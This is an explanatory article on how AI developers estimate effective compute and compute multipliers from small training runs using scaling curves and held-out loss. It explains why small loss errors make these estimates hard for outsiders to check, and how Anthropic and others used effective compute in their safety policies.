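# How AI developers measure effective compute with small training runs, and why outsiders cannot check the results

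## Training compute, held-out loss and scaling curves

Effective compute measures AI progress as the amount of computing power an older training method would have needed to produce a model as good as a new one. It reflects both the computing power used to train the new model and the quality of its training method. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, try to improve both at once. They use more processors, and they change the model's architecture, the text it learns from, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and many settings. A recipe is everything that defines a training method except its scale.

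Suppose a new recipe reaches a certain result with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and an older recipe, the baseline, would have needed 3 × 10²⁴. The physical compute is the 10²⁴ operations the developer actually used. The effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴, and the compute multiplier is 3. Both of these last two figures depend on which baseline the developer chooses. To calculate them, the developer needs a way to count operations and a curve showing how good a model the baseline recipe produces with a given number of operations. Both go back to research on "scaling laws" that teams at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2020 and 2022.

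### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on AI regulation, distinguishes this total from the speed of the hardware, which engineers measure in operations per second. An Nvidia A100 processor is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at that speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

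Developers and outsiders mostly estimate total training compute, C, with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error and takes about four more operations per parameter.

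Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. About 3,100 A100s would take a week to do this much computation at their rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.

The rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, compared the rule with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. Estimates differ more for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, the paper's method gives 5.76 × 10²³, and DeepMind's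 original figure was 6.3 × 10²³. A difference of about a quarter hardly matters when models differ in compute by a factor of a thousand, but it could hide a modest improvement in a training recipe, so anyone comparing two recipes has to count compute the same way for both.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, N counts only the active parameters. Published compute totals also cover different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, leaves reinforcement learning out of the compute estimate for its own model. Its figures for other models come from public reports that differ in which stages they count.

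### Pretraining and post-training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model access it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods developers apply mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge corpus.

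Compute for reinforcement learning is calculated differently because the model first has to generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a typical breakdown. Generating an answer takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, scoring it with a reference copy of the model takes another 2, and the update takes the usual 6. The total is 10, or 8 without the reference copy.

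Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they knew of hardly any case above 14%. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The fine-tuning shares are from 2024, before the surge of work on reinforcement learning that Raschka describes for 2025 and 2026, and may no longer hold.

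### What held-out loss measures

The standard measure of a pretrained model is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns a probability to "chocolate" given the words "I really like", and to each other token in the sentence given the words before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

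For example, if the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like", the negative logarithms would be 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss. Doubling the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and changing nothing else would lower the loss to 2.07. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

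Researchers also call this number cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. In the example, perplexity is 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The loss is a fair test only on text the model did not learn from, since a model can partly memorize its training data. Developers therefore hold some text out. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of the roughly 23 billion tokens in their dataset. Keeping such text clean gets harder as training sets grow, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher on language-modelling tests might owe something to leakage, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text. (For their scaling experiments they used the training loss instead. Each run saw less than one full pass of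 the data, so nearly every token was new to the model when it came up.)

A model's loss also depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens. Measured in bits per byte, a version of the loss that does not depend on the tokens, Chinchilla scored 0.337 on computer code from GitHub and 0.667 on general web text, because the code was easier to predict. Comparisons over time therefore need a fixed test set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes one such set, taken from OpenAI's own codebase, on which the company measured 13 of its models.

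Held-out loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point and also lists drawbacks of using loss as a basis for safety limits.

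### The scaling curve

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A scaling curve is a line fitted to such results for one recipe. In its common form it reads

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C the training compute.

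E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Many continuations of "I really like" are reasonable, so even a perfect model could not reliably predict which one the writer chose. A sets the size of the removable part of the loss. If two recipes have the same E and a, but one has half the other's A, that recipe has half the removable loss at every level of compute. The exponent a determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as compute grows. The loss minus E, plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, is a straight line with slope −a. Developers like this form because they can extend the line to estimate the loss at larger amounts of compute.

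Why should the loss behave so regularly? Hoffmann and colleagues offer a partial answer by splitting it into three sources. Some of it is the unpredictability of the text. Some arises because a model with a limited number of parameters cannot represent every pattern in language, and some because the model has seen a limited amount of text and made a limited number of adjustments. Their fit to over 400 training runs gave

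L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

More compute allows more parameters and more tokens, so both fractions shrink gradually. Averaging over many predictions presumably also keeps the decline gradual, since no single thing the model learns can change the total much. Theory does not give the values of the exponents. For very simple networks, it suggests that the parameter term should shrink with the square root of N, an exponent of 0.5. For the data term, general results on this kind of optimization allow an exponent of at most 0.5. The measured exponents are clearly lower.

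If a developer always divides compute between N and D in the best way, the two fractions shrink at the same rate and the formula reduces to the simple curve above, with a = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. The fitted values then imply the following losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.91 | 2.60 |
| 10²² | 0.45 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 |
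| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 |

Halving the removable loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Tiny differences in loss therefore matter a lot to developers, because far down the curve, lowering the loss by a few hundredths takes a large multiple of compute.

The constants are less reliable than the curve's general shape. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without E and got an exponent of 0.05. They knew that the loss must level off above zero, but saw no sign of this in their data. Their exponent applies to the whole loss and the 0.15 only to the part above E, so the two are not comparable. In any fit that includes E, changing the estimate of E also changes a. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data to re-examine their estimates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating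 a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

### Compute-optimal and overtrained models

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest loss. To find it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, loss fell as model size increased, reached a minimum at the best size, and then rose. As budgets grew, the best size and the best number of tokens rose in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter.

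In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In the following years, developers built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model and normally declines over a run. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same length. Loss measured partway through such a run, before the learning rate has finished declining, is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, and this skewed the comparison between model size and data. The earlier team's models were also much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters, and the line of best results for each amount of compute bends slightly as models grow.

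DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test whether a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same compute. It had about the same compute budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The fitted formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

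Many developers now deliberately train models that are smaller than the compute-optimal size. A model is trained once, but running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, so a smaller model saves compute each time it is used. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the practice of training small models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Such models are overtrained, meaning that a larger model would have reached a lower loss with the same training compute. By the fitted formula, a model of 10 billion parameters would need roughly 14 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take about one and a half times Chinchilla's compute, but running it would take a seventh as much per token, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens of use. These figures are rough because the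 formula is well outside its tested range here. An overtrained model's loss lies above the best curve its recipe could achieve, so a comparison between recipes can go wrong if only one of the models is overtrained.

### Why developers test ideas in small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically train a large model only once. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about ten thousand A100s for a year at their rated speed, so developers don't repeat one to test whether a new optimizer helped. A run of 10²¹ FLOP needs only five A100s for a week, and a developer can run hundreds of these.

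Developers try out changes at small scale, often through ablations, which add or remove one change to see what it contributes. For Chinchilla, DeepMind switched from an optimizer called Adam to a variant called AdamW, and Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two on models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. AdamW finished with the lower loss, but it overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through training. Someone who had stopped the runs halfway to save money would have picked the wrong optimizer. Results also vary by chance. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the random starting point alone changed the loss in their experiments by roughly 0.02.

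A small run yields a slightly lower loss, using perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the model the developer plans to build. The developer then has to turn that gain into a claim about effective compute.

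## How a compute multiplier is calculated from small runs

To convert a lower loss into a compute figure, a developer estimates how much compute the baseline would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early statement of this idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They argued that gains in accuracy are harder to interpret than reductions in the compute needed for a fixed result, since a five-point gain from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. They therefore counted the training operations that later networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, which amounts to a halving every 16 months.

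Language-model developers can use held-out loss where Hernandez and Brown used accuracy. They can also use an old recipe's scaling curve to estimate how much compute it would need to catch up, instead of retraining it until it does. Hernandez and Brown had already suggested using scaling curves this way where the actual runs would cost too much.

### The two definitions

Let C_base(L) be the compute at which the baseline reaches a loss L, and C_new(L) the compute at which the new recipe reaches the same loss. The compute multiplier is

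M(L) = C_base(L) / C_new(L)

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) define the compute multiplier this way in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, where they use it to compare model architectures. A multiplier of 1.25 means that the baseline needs 25% more compute than the new recipe, or that the new recipe needs 20% less, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. A multiplier below 1 means that the new recipe is less efficient than the baseline.

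Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run times the multiplier. If the run used C_new(L) operations, the product is C_base(L).

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the multiplier is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. Effective compute, measured against the 2025 recipe, has grown tenfold in a year, by a factor of 3 from more computing power and about 3.3 from the better recipe. Davidson guesses that companies calculate their efficiency gains roughly this way.

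The baseline in this calculation can be made larger, but it cannot use better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by imagining 2012 models scaled up with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. They got this figure by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by the 25-fold gain in image-recognition efficiency by 2018. They called the estimate speculative, and it rests on a large assumption, since many of the largest experiments did not involve image recognition.

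The multiplier can also vary with the level of loss or compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of compute, so a single figure such as 1.25 is the function's value at one chosen scale.

### The procedure

No closed developer has published its full procedure, so outsiders must reconstruct it from published research. The most detailed account from a company is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model. It gives the formula, the sizes of the test models and the weight the company puts on different kinds of text. The texts are private, and the account of the method omits the constants of the fitted curve. Academic papers fill in most of the rest.

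1. Train the baseline recipe at several sizes and record the compute and the final held-out loss of each run.
2. Fit the scaling curve L(C) = E + A·C^(−a) to these results.
3. Train the new recipe at matching sizes and record the same two numbers.
4. For each of the new runs, find the compute at which the baseline's curve reaches the same loss. Solving the equation for C gives C_base = (A/(L − E))^(1/a).
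5. Divide this by the compute the new run used.

Developers call the series of runs in the first step a scaling ladder. Microsoft AI's ladder has eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, and the number of layers determines every other dimension of the model. Within one experiment, the company trains every model on the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 when it is testing an architecture.

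*ArchSpace* (2026), a project for recording research on model architectures, contains a much smaller ladder. These are the best runs of its Qwen3.5 baseline at each compute budget.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 million | 1.48 billion | 3.474 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 202 million | 2.02 billion | 3.255 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 407 million | 3.42 billion | 3.035 |
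| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 736 million | 5.81 billion | 2.877 |
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 1.21 billion | 12.0 billion | 2.713 |

Each row shows the best run from a search, so most of the work in building a baseline curve goes into runs that are left off it. For every model depth, the researchers tried four peak learning rates and combined each with up to five batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments).

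Matching the new recipe to the baseline in the third step takes some judgment, because the best settings for one recipe may be poor for another. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares standard optimizers such as Adam with newer ones such as Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of parameters together. The best ratio on their data was 9.6 training tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, so using Adam's ratio for Muon would slightly understate Muon's performance. Chen and colleagues avoid this by finding the best sizes and settings separately for each architecture before comparing the curves.

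### A worked example

Suppose the baseline's removable loss, the part above E, is 0.80·(C/10²⁰)^(−0.10). That gives 0.80 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.635 at 10²¹ FLOP. A developer trains a new recipe with 10²¹ FLOP and reaches a removable loss of 0.600.

Setting the baseline's formula equal to 0.600 gives the compute the baseline would need to match the new recipe. Then (C/10²⁰)^(−0.10) is 0.600/0.80, or 0.75, so C/10²⁰ is 0.75^(−10), or 17.8, and C is 1.78 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is the run's effective compute. The new recipe used 10²¹ FLOP, so the multiplier is 1.78.

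If the developer then trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the same multiplier, the model's effective compute is 1.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This assumes that the multiplier stays the same across four orders of magnitude of compute, but it may well change.

A difference in loss of only 0.035 has become a 78% difference in compute. Small errors in the loss grow in the same way:

| New recipe's loss above E | Multiplier |
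|---|---|
| 0.580 | 2.49 |
| 0.595 | 1.93 |
| 0.600 | 1.78 |
| 0.605 | 1.63 |
| 0.620 | 1.28 |

With an error of 0.005, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.63 to 1.93. With an error of 0.02, roughly the effect of the random starting point in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, it could be anywhere from 1.28 to 2.49.

### Why flat curves magnify small errors

The multiplier is calculated from the horizontal gap in compute between two curves, but the experiment measures the vertical gap in loss. When the curves are nearly flat, a small error in loss causes a large error in the multiplier. For small errors, the percentage error in the multiplier is roughly the percentage error in the loss above E divided by the exponent a. In the example, an error of 0.005 is 0.83% of the 0.600 loss above E, and dividing by the exponent of 0.10 gives an error of about 8% in the multiplier. If the exponent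 were 0.5, the same error in loss would change the multiplier by less than 2%.

Qiu and colleagues give an example with an even flatter curve. Estimates of the exponent for language models go as low as 0.05, and at that value a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute.

The same error in loss also changes the multiplier more at higher compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the baseline's loss in the example would be only 0.25 above E. An error of 0.005 would be 2% of that gap and would change the multiplier by about 20%.

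Researchers can reduce the error due to chance by training each version several times, in pairs that share the same initial parameters and the same order of training text. Chance then tends to shift both models' losses in the same direction, so the difference between them varies less than it would between unrelated runs. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) used three such pairs, each with a different random starting point, to test a small change to how a model tracks word positions. At 217 million parameters, the difference in loss was only 0.0066, but the new version had the lower loss in all three pairs, and its worst run was better than the old version's best. At 608 million parameters, the new version's results also varied less from run to run, which helps offset the growing sensitivity of the curve. However, the two largest models, with 1.3 and 2.5 billion parameters, had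 only one run for each version.

Repeating runs doesn't correct errors in the fitted curve. Karypis and colleagues fitted three constants to five baseline models, and almost any value of E between 0.3 and 1.0 fitted their data tolerably well. The choice of E changed the multiplier for the largest model, which was 1.03 with the best-fitting E, 1.12 with an E of 1.0 and 0.98 with an E of 0.3. The last figure must be wrong. It implies that the new version was less efficient than the old one, but the new version had lower loss at every size they trained. The fitted curve had missed the baseline's results by more than the gain they were trying to measure.

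For this reason they preferred to join the baseline's results with straight lines and read the compute off those lines. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing optimizers. For example, in ArchSpace, a second baseline, OLMo3, reaches a loss of 3.2975 with 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That loss lies between the first two rows of the Qwen3.5 ladder. On a straight line between those rows, plotted against the logarithm of compute, Qwen3.5 reaches the same loss with 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. OLMo3 therefore has a multiplier of about 0.81 at this scale, with Qwen3.5 as the baseline.

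Drawing the line against compute itself, rather than its logarithm, would give 0.87. The true curve lies below any straight line between two of its points, so the line overstates how much compute the baseline needs. Karypis and colleagues use the logarithmic scale because the curve is closer to straight there. Joining the points also works only within the range of the baseline runs. When the new recipe's best run beats all of them, researchers have to extend the last line or go back to a fitted curve.

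### Which result to match

Most published comparisons match recipes on held-out loss, but an evaluation score would also work if it rose smoothly with compute. For methods that developers apply after pretraining, a score is often the only sensible choice. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains how to do this with published results. The researcher finds a smaller model that, with some enhancement, scores at least as high as a larger model without it, then divides the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. If the smaller model scores higher, the ratio is a lower bound, because matching its score without the enhancement might take an even larger model.

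Microsoft AI gives several reasons for comparing pretraining recipes by loss rather than benchmark scores. Small models often can't yet handle the multiple-choice format, so their scores are a poor measure of what they know. Trivial formatting details also affect scores. In one common coding benchmark, for example, the instructions and problems use different line-ending characters. Long written answers take time to generate, and grading them may require another model. Loss avoids most of these problems because it measures next-token prediction, the task the model is trained on.

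A compute multiplier can differ depending on whether it is based on loss or benchmark scores. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with ten alternatives. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon gave a speedup of about 1.1 over AdamW when measured by loss. But Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98%, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. That difference may be noise, but a developer who matched the two optimizers on benchmark scores would have found no gain from Muon.

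Even when developers all use loss, the multiplier depends on the text they measure it on. Microsoft AI enlarged the pool from which a mixture-of-experts model chooses eight experts, the sub-networks that process each token. Going from 256 to 1,024 experts gave a multiplier of about 1.41 on general-knowledge text and 1.13 on multilingual text. For its overall figure of 1.35, the company combined nearly 40 sets of text in five categories, giving computer code half the weight, science and mathematics 17.5% each, general knowledge 10% and multilingual text 5%. A company that cared mainly about translation would have calculated a much lower multiplier from the same training runs. ArchSpace gives equal weight to the loss on each of eleven collections, including web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts and Wikipedia.

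I don't think any of these weightings is wrong as such.

### How well the baseline was tuned

A poorly tuned baseline makes a new recipe look better than it is. Wen and colleagues found that many earlier papers had compared new optimizers with AdamW run with settings taken from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made training up to twice as fast, which was as large a speedup as many papers had claimed for new optimizers.

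Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimizer with similar care. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. In one of their examples, doubling the length of the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and halving the batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This fall of 0.035 equals the new recipe's entire advantage in the worked example. After this tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

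Giving both recipes identical settings doesn't solve the problem either, because the best settings for one may not suit the other. The Lion optimizer did best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW did best with about 0.1. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should have tuned, and recommends giving each method a comparable tuning budget.

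Careful researchers can still disagree about whether a speedup lasts as models grow. Qiu and colleagues tested Muon and two similar optimizers on models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found a steady speedup of around 1.4 times, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen the speedup shrink. Qiu's team adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by a fixed rule as the models grew, and the speedup quickly disappeared when they left the rule out. They suspect that poorly chosen settings for the larger models explain much of the disagreement in the literature, though differences between the experiments make this hard to settle.

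The choice of baseline can matter more than its tuning. Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model that gains extra layers partway through training. It matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a collection of benchmarks called CORE with about 20 times less compute. Compared with a standard architecture that they had trained and tuned themselves, its multiplier at the same budget was 1.8, measured on loss. The 20-fold figure also includes whatever else changed in training between 2020 and 2026, and it is based on benchmark scores instead of loss.

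One of those changes was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that this rule alone cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. If the baseline still follows the 2020 advice, a new recipe's multiplier includes that gain. A company's own baseline is presumably the recipe for its last model, which its engineers had good reason to tune well. The company can still overstate its progress if it compares a heavily tuned new recipe with settings nobody has revisited for a year.

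### Operations, time and money

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines speedup as the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount the new method needs. The resource could be tokens, training steps, operations or seconds. The speedup can differ depending on which is used, because some operations run faster than others on real hardware.

Microsoft AI calculated the multiplier in both operations and training time for one design decision. Its model alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones, and the company compared this with the more common design, which has experts in every layer. One version of the common design was slightly better when measured in operations, with a multiplier of 1.03. But its multiplier was 0.82 when measured in training time on the company's own hardware and software, and Microsoft AI kept the alternating layers.

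For most experiments the company counts operations anyway. Engineers have often spent years speeding up the software for established designs, so a new design may look slow only because nobody has done that work for it yet. Counting operations also means that a change that keeps the processors busier during training doesn't affect the multiplier, even if it makes the next model much cheaper to train.

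Hernandez and Brown also counted operations, and left out gains from better use of the processors and from lower-precision arithmetic. They used another fixed level of image-recognition accuracy to show how large such gains could be. The operations needed to reach it had fallen tenfold in about four years. In a public contest to train a model to that level cheaply, the cost had dropped by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and cloud computing, which should not count as a better recipe. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that better algorithms double effective compute about every nine months, but says its method also picks up improvements in the software libraries that run neural networks on processors.

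The choice of what to count as compute matters most when the gain is small. Wen and colleagues measure speedups in training tokens, which leaves out the extra calculations that optimizers such as Muon do at every step. A good implementation can keep these below 10% of the total, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold gain in tokens. Qiu and colleagues count the operations for running and training the model but leave out the optimizer's own.

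### When multipliers can be multiplied

A new recipe usually contains many changes, and their separate gains can sometimes be multiplied. Suppose a developer replaces recipe A with recipe B, and later B with recipe C. If C_A, C_B and C_C are the amounts of compute the recipes need to reach a given loss, the multiplier from A to B is C_A/C_B and the multiplier from B to C is C_B/C_C. Their product is C_A/C_C, the multiplier from A to C. For example, multipliers of 1.2 and 1.3 combine to give 1.56.

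The product of the two multipliers is guaranteed to be exact only when the developer measures both steps at the same loss. In practice the second measurement may come from larger models with a lower loss, and then the product is exact only if the multipliers don't change with scale. Microsoft AI produces a chain of such multipliers because it tests each change against the latest ladder and includes the changes it accepts in the next one.

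Gains that researchers measured separately against the same old baseline may overlap, so multiplying them can overstate the total. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding an operation that rescales the signal between blocks of layers and mixes in an earlier signal gave a multiplier of 1.25 at 10²⁰ FLOP. A model that used this operation and also grew during training reached 1.55. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.55 would give 1.94 but count the operation twice. Growing the model added a factor of 1.55/1.25, or 1.24.

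Overlap is harder to spot when two changes look unrelated but fix the same weakness. The method that Karypis and colleagues tested lets the model learn a set of frequencies that researchers normally fix in advance. They also found that changing only the number used to calculate the usual frequencies achieved about 60% of the gain. A developer who had already changed that number would get much less from the new method than its published multiplier suggests.

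Hernandez and Brown ran into the same difficulty when they tried to explain their 44-fold gain. They could split it into two factors that multiply to 44, because the most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Splitting the gain between ideas was much harder. Batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range, had by itself cut the compute for another accuracy target 14-fold. The architecture of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, reduced compute by a factor of 4.3. Multiplying these two gives 60, already more than the total. One of the later networks failed to learn when they trained it without batch normalization, so they had no loss or accuracy from which to calculate a separate multiplier.

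Gains from separate changes to a training recipe may combine in ways that are hard to predict. A developer can avoid this problem by training models of several sizes with the complete new recipe and comparing them with the old baseline, which gives one multiplier for all the changes together.

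## What developers have said about tracking effective compute

Most of what AI companies have said in public about effective compute is in their safety policies. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, has to decide how much stronger a model can become before the next round of tests. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all defined that interval in terms of effective compute. OpenAI dropped the measure in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 policy doesn't include it either.

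### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to the abilities of its models. The definition was "roughly the amount of compute it would have taken to train a model" without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning. The company planned to measure it by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example by using cross-entropy loss on a test set. The policy did not name the older training recipe used as the baseline or describe the test set.

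Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools a model can use.

Anthropic built a safety buffer into the tests, aiming for them to give a warning when a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of the warning level in one round could have four times as much effective compute by the next, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the level of real concern. That remaining margin would allow training to continue while staff ran the tests.

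A factor of 1.5 is a thin margin because estimates of effective compute are so sensitive to small errors in loss. On the previous section's invented baseline curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss of a model with 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute would use up the whole margin. Testing in the middle of a run adds another difficulty, because a developer who estimated effective compute directly from the loss of an unfinished run would get too low a figure and might test too late.

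Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after about a year, in version 2.0 of its policy, which also extended the three-month interval to six months. The company released version 2.0 in October 2024 with a review of how well it had kept to the first version, which is on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It reported that in one area of risk it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the danger minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

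### How the 2.x versions changed the definition

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the factor of four. It required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met this standard if it had at least four times the effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

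A footnote gave a more exact definition than the one from 2023. Effective compute increased by a factor of K if a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks improved as much as it would from training the baseline model with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but did not publish the weights. Microsoft AI's results on different kinds of text show how much the weights can matter.

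In the same footnote, Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric. The policy still used effective compute to decide when to pause or limit training. If a model required stronger security that was not yet in place, the company would pause the training of any other model whose effective compute reached that of the first. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the stronger safeguards were in place.

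An appendix contains the only yearly growth rate in the policy. One of the danger thresholds was an AI system that could dramatically speed up AI development, and Anthropic needed a normal pace to compare it with. It estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024:

4.2 (physical compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

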